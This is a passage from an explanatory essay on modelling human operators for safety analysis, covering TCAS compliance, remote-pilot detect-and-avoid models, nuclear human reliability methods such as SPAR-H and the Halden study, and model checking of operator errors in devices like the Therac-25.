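On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. A controller who did not know this told the Tupolev crew to descend, and they did. The Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

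The standard pilot response specifies how late and how hard a pilot manoeuvres, but assumes the pilot always manoeuvres in the right direction. At Überlingen, one crew's compliance with TCAS offered no protection because the other crew did the opposite of what TCAS told them. That same month, EUROCONTROL (2002) described a similar conflict between controller and TCAS instructions, in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to descend a few seconds before TCAS told the crew of an oncoming ATR 72 to do the same.

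ICAO (2002) asked governments to make sure that airlines had procedures for responding to TCAS and trained their crews in them. IATA now tells airlines that pilots should follow the TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's. Engineers also changed the logic so that version 7.1 of TCAS can reverse an instruction in some situations where version 7.0 did not, including encounters between two equipped aircraft, as EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) illustrates.

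### Measuring crews, or taking them out of the loop

Regulators and manufacturers have responded to poor compliance partly by measuring it. EUROCONTROL lists failure to follow TCAS among its top five operational risks, and IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* shows airlines how to assess their own crews from onboard flight data. Unlike a researcher with anonymous radar tracks, an airline can then retrain crews or look for the cause.

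Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot follow the instruction. This removes the pilot's reaction delay from the safety argument, though the crew still has to leave the function engaged. Michalski and Drozdowski found little difference in compliance between aircraft families, but they did not separate aircraft with automatic following from those without it, so their results can't show how much automatic following helps. Airbus also has a function intended to prevent unnecessary warnings, which could reduce the number of instructions that crews feel free to ignore.

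The European Union (2025) accepts ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large crewed aircraft, as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1. The requirement to carry one of these systems does not apply to uncrewed aircraft, whose pilots sit at a screen on the ground.

### A model for pilots who choose their own manoeuvre

Aviation rules require pilots to see and avoid other traffic. A remote pilot can't look out of the window, so uncrewed aircraft need a detect-and-avoid system, which tracks nearby aircraft and displays them at the ground station. In the design that the US standards body RTCA was considering, the display marks which headings and altitudes are safe, and the pilot chooses the manoeuvre. The pilot aims to stay "well clear", a much wider margin than is needed to avoid a collision. An aircraft is no longer well clear when the closest approach is at most 35 seconds away, the predicted horizontal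 gap is at most 4,000 feet, and the vertical gap is at most 450 feet.

A delay and an acceleration cannot describe this pilot, who decides when to manoeuvre, in which direction and how far. Guendel, Kuffner and Maki (2017), in *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions*, built a model at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that draws each of these at random from distributions fitted to experiments. They wanted to reproduce what pilots do, not how they think. The timing has four parts:

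| Stage | What the pilot is doing | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial delay | Noticing the alert and forming a plan | 5 seconds |
| Coordination | Getting the controller's approval | 11 seconds |
| Execution | Entering the manoeuvre and sending it | 3 seconds |
| Update | Waiting before another manoeuvre | 3 to 24 seconds, depending on the alert |

On average, the first manoeuvre therefore starts about 19 seconds after an ordinary alert. For the most urgent alerts, the model omits coordination, which cuts the average to 8 seconds. The initial delay averages five seconds, as in the standard TCAS response, but it follows an exponential distribution, so about one simulated pilot in seven takes more than ten seconds.

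To pick a direction, the model first compares left with right, then up with down, and finally the preferred option from each pair. If one option leads to a less severe alert, the model always picks it. Otherwise it picks the smaller turn or altitude change with a probability of 80%. This rule predicted the direction of about 80% of real turns, compared with about 60% for a rule based on right of way. The model then adds a margin, which averages 30° beyond the smallest safe turn when the pilot turns in the easier direction.

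The data came mainly from three experiments with 26, 27 and 50 pilots. The first two used pilots of uncrewed aircraft, eight of whom took part in both, and the third used pilots of crewed aircraft. Guendel and colleagues took most of the final values from the second experiment and the coordination time from NASA recordings of pilots talking to a person playing the controller.

### Validation with the same pilots

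Guendel and colleagues needed all their data to build the model, so they had none left to test it. Instead, they compared the model with how often pilots in the second experiment lost the well-clear margin or had a near mid-air collision, outcomes they had not used in fitting. They simulated each of the experiment's 18 encounters 1,000 times and scaled the results to the number of real trials. The model produced about 34 losses of well clear, compared with 38 for the pilots, and 0.14 near mid-air collisions, compared with none for the pilots.

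The agreement on well clear is good, but the near-collision result is almost uninformative. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 18 encounters, for a total of 486 trials. Even if every trial were independent, observing no near-collisions would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%, about twenty times what the model predicted.

Errors in both directions are also not visible in the totals. The model did worse than the pilots in one encounter and better in two, including the one that the pilots found hardest. In the two where it did better, an ordinary alert quickly became urgent. The model did not include the call to the controller, while some pilots may have waited for approval. This kind of error is more worrying for a safety case because the model was too optimistic where pilots struggled.

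The model was meant to show whether RTCA's draft requirements were adequate. In a demonstration that assumed perfect tracking of the other aircraft, Guendel and colleagues simulated a million encounters with and without the system and obtained a risk ratio of 0.039 for near mid-air collisions and 0.132 for losing well clear. About 44% of the remaining near-collisions occurred in encounters that would have been harmless if the pilot had done nothing. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Detect and Avoid Evaluation of Guidance, Alerting, and Surveillance (DEGAS) pilot model* makes the same model available as software, for use with NASA's guidance algorithm.

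### Pilots who know an encounter is coming

The volunteers in the second experiment were told to avoid conflicts and met one every few minutes. Their initial delay averaged 3.9 seconds. Guendel and colleagues suspected that the pilots had been "primed for a quick response" and used five seconds in the model, roughly the average across the first two experiments. The longer delay makes the model more cautious, but pilots in both experiments were expecting traffic, so neither average shows how long an unsuspecting pilot would take.

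Pilots who expect an alert are also watching the screen, so the experiment can't measure how often a pilot six hours into a quiet flight would miss or doubt one. The model assumes that every pilot eventually responds to an alert that lasts. If, hypothetically, one pilot in ten did nothing, the risk ratio would rise from 0.039 to about 0.135.

Repetition also changes which manoeuvre pilots choose. One volunteer reported switching to altitude changes after several runs in which the other aircraft had turned towards them. That was sensible in the experiment but may not be in real traffic. Giving pilots other work helps to some extent. Guendel and colleagues gave pilots small system checks, and Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, put airline pilots into a busy simulated stream of arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth. Later NASA work on uncrewed aircraft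 still relied on scripted conflicts, and Monk, Rorie and colleagues (2020), in *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, recruited serving drone pilots specifically to avoid them.

Analysts can at least find out how much the uncertainty matters. *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2023) describes a European model for the uncrewed version of ACAS X that includes the pilot's situational awareness as well as the delay and strength of the response. In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (2024), the same researchers found that the aircraft oscillated and never passed each other with some pilot settings and encounter geometries. They advise testing a broad range of pilot behaviour, since a test with a single setting could miss such a failure.

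Guendel and colleagues expect pilots' habits to change once these systems are in regular use, and say the model will need to be rechecked periodically. The data should be easier to get than for TCAS, because a remote pilot's commands pass through a ground station that can record them to the second.

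## Nuclear control rooms: predicting the probability of human error

Nuclear operators almost never face a serious accident, so there is very little data on how they respond to one, whereas pilots respond to collision warnings often enough for researchers to count what they do. A plant's safety analysis must still include the probability that its operators will respond wrongly. Analysts estimate this human error probability using a family of methods called human reliability analysis.

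The analyst starts with a crew failure that would affect the plant, such as not starting emergency cooling in time, and breaks the task into steps: noticing the problem, finding the right procedure, deciding to act and operating the valves. The analyst takes a base probability of error for each step from a table, raises or lowers it for conditions such as stress, lack of time or a poor display, and combines the results into one probability that the crew will fail at the task.

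Analysts then enter that number in the plant's event trees and fault trees. An event tree begins with something going wrong and branches at each safety function, depending on whether the function works. A fault tree starts from the failure of one function and shows which combinations of broken components and human errors could cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its main water supply once in ten years, that the backup pumps then fail one time in 1,000, and that the crew then fails to start emergency cooling with a probability of 0.0385. This sequence would damage the reactor core about once in 260,000 years (0.1 × 0.001 × 0.0385 per year). With a human error probability of 0.001, it would do so once in ten million years.

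### Where the base numbers come from

The oldest widely used method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain developed at Sandia Laboratories and had applied to nuclear power by 1975. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), published as a draft and finalized in 1983, describes the method and lists the probabilities of specific errors. For example, an operator who ticks off the items in a written procedure has a probability of 0.001 of skipping any given item if the list has up to ten items, and 0.003 if it is longer.

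These figures are less empirical than they look. Control rooms had produced few usable records of error, so Swain and Guttmann drew heavily on other industrial and military work and on their own judgement.

THERP also accounts for errors that occur in clusters. A crew that has misunderstood the situation at one step is likely to get the next step wrong too, so multiplying the two separate probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance of both errors. The analyst chooses a level of dependence between the steps, and a formula gives the probability of the second error given the first. If *N* is the probability that the second step would fail on its own, the formula is (1 + *N*)/2 for high dependence and (1 + 6*N*)/7 for moderate dependence. Two independent errors with a probability of 0.01 each occur together one time in 10,000. With high dependence, the second error has a probability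 of 0.505, and the pair occurs about one time in 200.

### One SPAR-H calculation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a simpler method called SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis). It has only two base error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst adjusts them with eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Later NRC guidance divides the work into five steps. The analyst decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both, rates the factors, calculates the probability, allows for dependence on earlier errors, and applies a minimum value.

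Take an operator who has already decided what to do and has to open a set of valves. Stress is high (a multiplier of 2), the task is moderately complex (2), and there is only just enough time (10). The other five factors are normal and have a multiplier of 1. The simple product is

0.001 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 0.04

When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H applies a correction. If *B* is the base probability and *M* is the product of the multipliers,

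*P* = *B* × *M* / (*B* × (*M* − 1) + 1) = 0.04 / 1.039 ≈ 0.0385

The correction makes little difference here, but without it the method can produce probabilities above 1. For example, a diagnosis with multipliers of 5, 5 and 10 would have a failure probability of 2.5, which the correction reduces to 0.72. The correction in effect multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the result cannot exceed 1.

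The analyst's judgements matter much more than the arithmetic, which is simple. If a second analyst thinks the operator has enough time, the result falls to 0.004. If a third thinks the operator still has to work out what is wrong, the diagnosis adds 0.29 and the total rises to about 0.33. Three analysts can therefore assess the same valves and differ by a factor of about 80 without any arithmetic errors. The factors also overlap. Lack of time causes stress, so an analyst who includes both may be counting one problem twice.

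The reason for setting the multiplier for high stress at 2 isn't obvious either. Boring and Blackman pointed out that the SPAR-H manual doesn't clearly explain where its multipliers come from. They traced most of them back to THERP, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is right.

### Fourteen crews at Halden

The first large test of such predictions against real crews took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which has a full-scope simulator of a pressurised water reactor. In this type of reactor, hot water from the core passes through steam generators, where it heats a separate water circuit. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports how 14 licensed crews handled a burst tube in a steam generator and a loss of the feedwater that keeps the steam generators full. Each accident had a basic and a complex version, making four scenarios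 with 15 defined failures.

Thirteen analysis teams produced 14 sets of predictions from descriptions of the scenarios. The teams did not know how the crews had performed, and the Halden staff who analysed the crews did not know the predictions. Simulator problems reduced the feedwater data to ten crews.

| What the crew had to do | Scenario | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a leaking relief valve within five minutes of closing it | Burst tube, complex | 7 of 7 |
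| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators were empty | Loss of feedwater, complex | 7 of 10 |
| Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator in time | Burst tube, complex | 7 of 14 |
| Reduce the reactor's pressure quickly | Burst tube, complex | 2 of 14 |
| Reduce the reactor's pressure quickly | Burst tube, basic | 1 of 14 |
| Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator in time | Burst tube, basic | 1 of 14 |
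| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators were empty | Loss of feedwater, basic | 0 of 10 |

Crews counted as failing had usually acted too late. All 14 crews eventually isolated the damaged steam generator in both versions. Dealing with the leaking valve within the five-minute limit was nearly impossible, because clear signs of the leak appeared only after that. The researchers deliberately set strict limits like this one because they needed some failures to compare with the predictions.

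In the complex loss of feedwater scenario, as in the 737 MAX accidents, false readings hid the problem. The emergency procedure tells the crew to begin "bleed and feed" (letting hot coolant out of the reactor through relief valves while pumping cold water in) when the water level in two steam generators falls below 12%. Two of the three level gauges were faulty and would never show less than 12%, so a crew that followed the instruction exactly would never start. Meanwhile, the procedure had them trying to restore water from another source, which the scenario made impossible.

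Two crews suspected the gauges but carried on with the other task, in one case because the supervisor disagreed with the operators. Three crews looked only at the current readings and never called up the trends, which would have shown that two steam generators had stopped emptying for no apparent reason. Two crews had the trends on the screen but were too absorbed in the procedure to notice what they showed.

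The three successes are no more reassuring, although all three crews would be recorded as having coped in a count of failures. Two of them had let the reactor's pressure rise, which triggered a different criterion for starting bleed and feed, and the third got extra time because it was slow to reduce the pressure in the steam generators. An expert observer rated the third crew 1, despite its success, because it had waited too long after spotting the faulty gauges.

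The crews were also one operator short, which added to their workload, and they used screens instead of the conventional panels they had at their own plant. The failure rate of seven in ten is therefore not an estimate of how often a full crew would fail in its own control room.

### How the predictions compared

The analysis teams gave very different probabilities for the same failure. Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each failure, the rest spanned about a factor of ten in the feedwater scenarios and up to a factor of 100 in the burst-tube scenarios.

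Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Some left diagnosis out of the calculation because they assumed that any trained crew could succeed by following a good procedure. Others described the difficulties correctly in their written analysis but still estimated a low probability of error. Methods that begin with a story of how the crew might go wrong, such as the French MERMOS and the American ATHEANA, tended to give richer and often accurate accounts of the crews' difficulties, but their probabilities were not reliably better. These methods depend on expert judgement to turn the story into a probability.

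No method in the Halden study was consistently cautious. The same method could give one of the highest probabilities for one failure and one of the lowest for another. This is a problem for regulators, who often use a simple method such as SPAR-H as a first screen, assuming that it overestimates the probability of error.

The data on the easy tasks could rule out very few predictions. When none of 14 crews failed a task, the NRC calculated a 90% range of 0.0001 to 0.13 for the true probability of failure, so two predictions that differed by a factor of a thousand could both be consistent with the result.

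The study produced one useful piece of evidence about dependence. All seven crews that started bleed and feed too late in the complex scenario still managed it before the core would have been damaged. With the steam generators empty, the trends had become flat lines at different levels, and the faulty gauges were easier to recognise. Most teams had used THERP's dependence rules, which raise the probability of a second failure after a first, and their predictions were too pessimistic. If the chance of a second failure had been about one half, as high dependence implies, all seven crews would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. Moderate dependence, with a chance of about one in seven, would produce that result a third of the time, so this is evidence against high dependence but not against dependence in general. THERP's rules set the level of dependence according to whether the crew, the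 place and the procedure are the same, and take too little account of new information reaching the crew.

### Same method, different analysts

The Halden study could not separate the effect of a method from the effect of the team using it, because only SPAR-H had two teams. A second study, at the training simulator of the South Texas Project nuclear plant, had at least two teams use each method. Nine teams used four methods to predict five failures in three scenarios. Unlike the Halden teams, they could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers.

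Only four crews took part, and they provided data on four of the possible failures. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that all four crews failed the hardest task, protecting the seals of the reactor's coolant pumps after a loss of cooling. Three failed to isolate a burst steam generator in time when the burst followed a loss of feedwater. No crew failed either of the other two tasks. Most teams of analysts ranked the tasks roughly correctly by difficulty, though many again underestimated the hardest one.

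Teams using the same method usually predicted probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. This was closer agreement than the Halden results had suggested. Liao and colleagues suggest that the plant visits may have helped, as may practice, since some analysts had worked on both studies. SPAR-H gave less consistent numbers than the other three methods. Predictions also varied widely for a burst tube with no complications, even though every team correctly identified it as the easiest task. Analysts apparently disagree about how often a trained crew fails in good conditions, and every adjustment for stress or time starts from that number.

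The NRC's report on the US study traces the differences to particular decisions. Teams that used a method from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US electricity industry's research body, had to estimate how long the crew would need:

| Task | Estimate, team 2 | Estimate, team 3 | What crews took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start bleed and feed | 21 minutes | 13 minutes | 10 to 17 minutes |
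| Isolate the burst steam generator after a loss of feedwater | 15 minutes | over 40 minutes | 34 minutes to over an hour |
| Isolate it in the simple scenario | 12 minutes | 10 minutes | 14 to 21 minutes |

In the simple scenario, even the fastest crew was slower than both estimates. The teams had mostly added up the time needed to read the cues and carry out the steps, with no allowance for distraction or for doing two things at once. When time is short, such an error affects the predicted failure probability more than anything else. For the pump seals, an estimate of seven minutes gave a failure probability of 0.01, while nine minutes gave 1.

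Other differences came from how the teams divided up the task. For the same task, one team calculated probabilities for 14 actions and another for two. Two teams agreed that the plant's condition would mask the burst tube, but one classed the operators' instruments as accurate, because the readings were late rather than wrong, and the other classed them as inaccurate. The first choice added almost nothing to the probability of failure and the second added 0.06. In another case, two teams heard the same account of the crews' training from the trainers. One counted it in the crews' favour, and the other decided the scenario was too hard for the training to help.

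Some of the agreement was also accidental. Teams with similar totals sometimes disagreed about whether the crew was more likely to misunderstand the situation or to understand it and then make a slip. The total is enough for an event tree, but a plant manager who wants to prevent the failure needs to know which error is more likely, because clearer instruments help prevent misunderstandings and better-designed controls help prevent slips.

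### What IDHEAS changed

After Halden, the NRC and EPRI began work on a hybrid, the Integrated Decision-tree Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), to reduce this variation. The NRC later developed a general version called the Integrated Human Event Analysis System.

The general version divides a task among five mental and practical functions: detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating between teams. The analyst has to consider how each function that the task requires could fail, which makes it harder to leave out diagnosis by oversight. IDHEAS also treats running out of time separately from making a mistake. If *P*(c) is the probability of a mistake given enough time, and *P*(t) is the probability that the crew needs longer than it has, the total is

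*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*(c)) × (1 − *P*(t))

To find *P*(t), the analyst treats the time crews need as a distribution. Suppose a crew has 8.5 minutes and the standard deviation of crews' times is 1.5 minutes. The chance of running out of time is 16% if the average time needed is seven minutes, and 63% if it is nine. Two analysts with those estimates would differ by a factor of four. The method makes their disagreement visible, but they would have to time some crews to settle it.

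The base numbers rest on a broader range of evidence than THERP's. The NRC's data report for the general version draws on records from nuclear plants and simulators, operations in other industries, and published experiments, but it still includes expert judgement.

### Automated plants and remote ships

The Halden and South Texas crews ran conventional reactors, with written procedures and several licensed people in the room. In a highly automated plant, or on an autonomous ship with an operator on shore, the person mostly watches and occasionally has to step in. The same method of breaking down the task still works well enough. A remote operator must notice that the ship needs help, understand the traffic around it, choose a manoeuvre and send the command, and can fail at any of these steps.

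A control-room base rate for skipping a line in a checklist is little help in predicting the errors of an operator who has supervised an autonomous system for five hours with nothing to do. That operator may fail to notice that there is a task at all, and complacency makes this more likely as the automation becomes more reliable. An analyst could add another multiplier for this, but would need evidence about supervisors to choose its value.

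Dependence between failures also becomes harder to judge. If a ship's software mistakes a fishing boat for a buoy, it may fail to avoid the boat and also display it to the operator as a buoy. The software's failure then makes the operator's failure more likely, as with the 737 MAX's sensor fault, so an event tree should not treat the two as independent. An operator responsible for six ships may also receive six requests at once in bad weather, so an error probability measured with one ship would not apply.

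### Is a ranking enough?

A fair criticism of these methods is that nobody can check the small probabilities. By the same arithmetic that applies to driver tests, researchers would need nearly 3,000 trials without a failure to support a human error probability of 0.001 with 95% confidence, and that many crews are not available. The aviation working group that developed a human error analysis after the 737 MAX accidents left out probabilities.

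Defenders reply that the exact values often don't matter. If the analysis correctly identifies the tasks that crews are most likely to fail, the plant can improve the procedures, displays and training for those tasks first. A ranking is also much easier to test. Halden's researchers could agree on which tasks were harder by looking at delays, near misses and confusion as well as failures, and they gave the ranking more weight than they gave to comparing individual probabilities with the uncertainty ranges.

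This is a good defence of human reliability analysis as a way of finding weak points, and the evidence partly supports it. Taken together, the predictions for the four hardest burst-tube tasks followed their order of difficulty, and most teams in the US study got the order nearly right. Individual analyses at Halden often did not, and some gave similar probabilities to tasks of very different difficulty.

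Ranking human errors correctly is a weaker defence of the event tree, because the analyst needs the actual probability of crew error. The analyst multiplies that probability by the failure rates of pumps and valves, then compares the total with a safety target. A regulator could not decide from a ranking alone, even a perfect one, whether to spend money on training or on a third pump.

Analysts can check how much the estimate matters by recalculating the risk with the human error probability set to 1. In the invented example at the start of this section, the frequency of core damage would rise from once in 260,000 years to once in 10,000. If the higher frequency is acceptable, the dispute about 0.0385 hardly matters. If it isn't, the safety case depends on the crew, and analysts should test crews on that task in a simulator that includes the misleading gauges.

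## Medical devices and simulated operators: searching for every harmful mistake

Human reliability analysts estimate how likely a crew is to fail at a task chosen in advance. For a small device with a keypad and a screen, engineers can instead start from a harm and search for any short series of mistakes that would cause it. Medical devices suit this approach because they have few buttons and an ordinary slip can do great damage. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), a study of a syringe driver, links many reported infusion pump incidents to unnoticed errors in interface design.

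Analysts can do the search by hand, as in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which goes through a breast-screening procedure step by step and lists the unsafe things that the radiographer or the patient could do. A manual list can include patients, who have no formal procedure to follow. But analysts have to think of every entry themselves, and there are soon too many combinations to check by hand. A model checker can go through them automatically.

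### How a model checker searches

The engineer describes the machine as a set of variables, each with a few possible values. One complete set of values is a state, and a step that changes some of them, such as pressing Enter to confirm the data, is a transition. The engineer also writes down a property that must hold in every state. The model checker starts from the initial states and follows every possible transition from each state it reaches, until it finds no new states. If a state violates the property, the program prints the steps that led there, known as a counterexample. If no state does, the engineer has a proof that the property holds throughout the model.

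The model has to include the operator too. The simplest option is an operator who can press any key at any time. A proof with this operator is strong because it assumes nothing about people, but many acceptable systems would fail the check. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, point out that a pilot can always crash the aircraft. For such systems, they model the operator's task and add a limited number of mistakes.

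### A radiation machine and its operator

Their main example is loosely based on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) counted six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

The machine has an electron mode for shallow tissue and an X-ray mode for deeper tissue. The X-ray mode uses a beam current about 100 times greater and needs a device called a spreader in the beam's path to even out and weaken the radiation, which can otherwise kill the patient.

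In the model, the screen has six states, the beam power has five (not set, electron, X-ray, and one for each change between the two levels), the spreader is in or out of place, and the beam is ready or not. These four variables alone allow 6 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 120 combinations. The property to check is

**G** ¬(beam fires ∧ power is at X-ray level ∧ spreader is out of place)

where **G** means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

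Bolton and colleagues describe the operator's task in a language called the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM). An EOFM is a task model drawn as a tree, with activities at the top and single actions, such as pressing a key, at the bottom. Conditions state when an activity may start, when it may repeat and when it is complete, and each branching point specifies whether the operator does all the parts in order, some of them in any order, or exactly one. The radiation machine needs three activities:

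| Activity | When it can start | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Select the mode | The screen is in edit mode | Presses X for an X-ray prescription or E for an electron prescription |
| Confirm the data | The screen shows the treatment data | Presses Enter if the data match the prescription, or Up to go back |
| Fire the beam | The screen is waiting to fire | Presses B once the beam is ready, or Up to go back |

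With an operator who followed this procedure exactly, the model checker visited 1,648 states in under a second and found no violation.

### One wrong key, noticed and corrected

The mistakes come from a catalogue by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, who classified errors by what an observer would see, whatever their cause. A translation program replaces every action in the tree with a structure that lets the operator perform the correct action, leave it out, repeat it, or do something else before, after or instead of it. An operator who should press E may press nothing, press E twice, or press X, Enter, Up or B. A counter keeps the number of mistakes within a limit set by the analyst. Swapping two neighbouring steps counts as two mistakes, because the operator skips one step and later goes back to it.

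When Bolton and colleagues allowed one mistake, the model checker found a violation after 44 seconds:

1. The prescription is for electrons, but the operator presses X. The machine selects X-ray power and moves the spreader into place.
2. The operator sees X-ray data on the screen and presses Up to go back.
3. The operator presses E. The spreader moves out of place, but the power has not yet dropped.
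4. The operator checks the data, which are now correct, and presses Enter. The machine indicates that the beam is ready.
5. The operator presses B, and the beam fires at X-ray power without the spreader.

Only the first key press is a mistake. The operator notices it and corrects it in the approved way, so an analyst working by hand could easily have recorded it as a harmless slip.

A Therac-25 operator had pressed nearly the same keys. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, the operator typed "x" instead of "e", a common slip because most treatments used X-rays, and moved the cursor up to correct it. The article's software section, reprinted on the website Computing Cases, explains that the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets and failed to register a correction made during that time. The overdose in the model has a different cause. The modelled machine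 registers the correction but changes the power too slowly, so an operator could avoid the overdose by waiting before firing. Waiting would not have helped on the Therac-25, because its software had already missed the correction.

Bolton and colleagues fixed the modelled machine by changing the rule for when the beam becomes ready, so that the power must first match the selected mode. The model checker then visited 114,708 states with one mistake allowed and found no violation. It also found none with two, three or four mistakes allowed. The 737 MAX investigators' argument supports this kind of fix, since the machine no longer relies on the operator to wait.

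The model checker looks only for the harm that the engineer has specified. Suppose the operator of the original design makes the opposite slip, pressing E for an X-ray patient and then correcting it. The beam could fire at electron power with the spreader in place, and the patient would receive far too little radiation. This underdose doesn't violate the specified property, so the model checker would not report it.

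### How the number of states grows

Bolton (2010), in *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods*, measured the cost of allowing more mistakes in the smallest possible task, which has a single step:

| Mistakes allowed | States if the operator has one possible action | States if the operator has four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 96 | 174 |
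| 2 | 360 | 1,430 |
| 3 | 1,152 | 10,710 |
| 4 | 3,360 | 74,850 |

With four possible actions, each mistake allowed after the first multiplies the number of states by seven or eight. In the 2012 tests, checking a task with only two steps, 16 possible actions and up to eight mistakes required more than the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. Bolton and colleagues recommend starting with a limit of one mistake and raising it until the analyst has learned enough or the search becomes too large for the computer.

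Surprisingly, the operator who can press anything takes less computation to check. In an early version of the radiation model, that operator produced 4,400 states, while the operator who followed the task with at most one mistake produced 45,290, largely because the model then has to track progress through the tree. Trying the unrestricted operator first therefore makes sense, because if the property holds, the safety case needs no human model for that hazard.

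A task model is still necessary for properties that depend on what the operator intends. For example, an engineer might want to prove that the patient always receives the prescribed type of treatment. An operator who presses keys at random will sometimes choose the wrong type, so that check will fail. Bolton also notes that a counterexample found with a task model shows what the operator was trying to do when things went wrong, which may suggest a better display or procedure.

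### Hazards that the first generators missed

Hollnagel's catalogue describes errors in single actions, but people also skip or repeat whole activities, for instance when an interruption makes them lose their place. To build such an error from single key presses, the analyst would have to allow many mistakes at once. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass developed a second generator, which makes the operator misapply the conditions for starting, repeating or finishing an activity. They used it on a pump that lets patients give themselves pain medication, and found a way for a practitioner's entry error to result in the patient receiving the wrong prescription.

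Each generator missed the hazard that the other found. *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* (Bolton, Molinaro and Houser, 2019) combined the two kinds of error in a third generator, which found both hazards. It also found no violations in either redesigned device when one mistake was allowed. The redesigned pump made the practitioner review the prescription before starting. In the paper's tests, the number of states grew only linearly as the number of allowed mistakes rose to 16, but the models can still be large. The model of the redesigned pump had about 1.2 billion states and took almost three hours to check.

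The two older generators are the best evidence of how far to trust a clean result. An analyst who had used only the first on the pump, or only the second on the radiation machine, would have obtained a clean result, backed by a valid proof, for a device with a known hazard.

### Learning a small model from a simulated driver

The steps an operator takes when following a procedure are fairly easy to draw as a tree, but keeping a safe distance from another car has no fixed sequence of steps. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) instead start from a simulated driver to find out when the automation should leave the driver alone, give a warning or brake. (HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, which here means machines that people and software control together.)

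Their driver runs in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, meaning a general program that imitates how people perceive, remember, decide and act. It works in cycles of about 50 milliseconds, and researchers add rules for the task in question. The simulated driver follows a car along a single-lane road and adjusts its acceleration according to the headway, the gap to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed:

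Δ*a* = *k*₁Δ*h* + *k*₂(*h* − *h*\*)Δ*t*

Here *h* is the headway in seconds, *h*\* is the headway the driver prefers, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the driver responds. The driver accelerates more when the gap is growing or larger than preferred, and less when it is shrinking or too small.

A full ACT-R model is too complex for the software that would calculate a safe rule from it, so Hajnorouzi and colleagues replace it with a small automaton, a list of states and transitions like those in the radiation model. The learning algorithm L\* feeds the simulated driver sequences of headways, rounded to four levels, and records which rules the driver uses and the resulting acceleration. The same headway can produce different responses depending on the readings before it. A reading at level 1 led to an acceleration of 0 when it followed a single reading at level 1, but −2 when it followed the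 sequence 1, 1, 2, 1. L\* treats two histories as the same state if every continuation it has tried produces the same responses after both. It then runs random sequences through both the automaton and the simulated driver and uses any disagreement to correct the automaton. The resulting automaton had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level.

The next step treats driving as a game between the automation and everything it can't control, including the driver, the car in front and sensor errors. The tool UPPAAL searches for a strategy that keeps the driver's car behind the car in front all the way to its destination, whatever the opponents do within the model. The strategy it found has three modes. The automation accepts the driver's acceleration when there is no hazard, gives the driver a hint to look again when the risk is low, and takes over and brakes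 when the headway or the time to collision falls below a limit. If no winning strategy exists, the designers can refine the driver model or give the automation more powers.

The last step is to run the strategy with the full ACT-R driver. If the car gets into danger, the automaton must have missed something about the driver, so the designers add the failed run to the learning data and repeat the process. Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe this loop but did not apply it in their driving study, which demonstrated the learned automaton, the strategy and some simulated driving under the strategy's control. At two of the three moments in the published run when the automation was purely in its hands-off mode, the car's acceleration differed from the driver's choice, and they do not explain why.

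The loop also has no formal stopping condition. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest stopping when performance reaches a threshold or when successive versions stop changing, but neither shows that the next run would be safe. They added the timing of the driver's responses to the automaton by hand, and the automaton always responds the same way to the same history, so it doesn't capture differences between drivers.

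The greatest weakness is the lack of data from real drivers. ACT-R approximates people and the automaton approximates ACT-R, but the loop can correct only the second approximation. If the simulated driver never looks at a phone, the automaton will not show what happens when a driver does, however many times the loop repeats. Hajnorouzi and colleagues adapted a driver model that earlier researchers had validated, which is a reasonable start, and they say that experiments with people are still necessary. A simulated driver can, however, be tested in thousands of dangerous situations that would be unethical or impractical to try with volunteers.

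### What the proof covers

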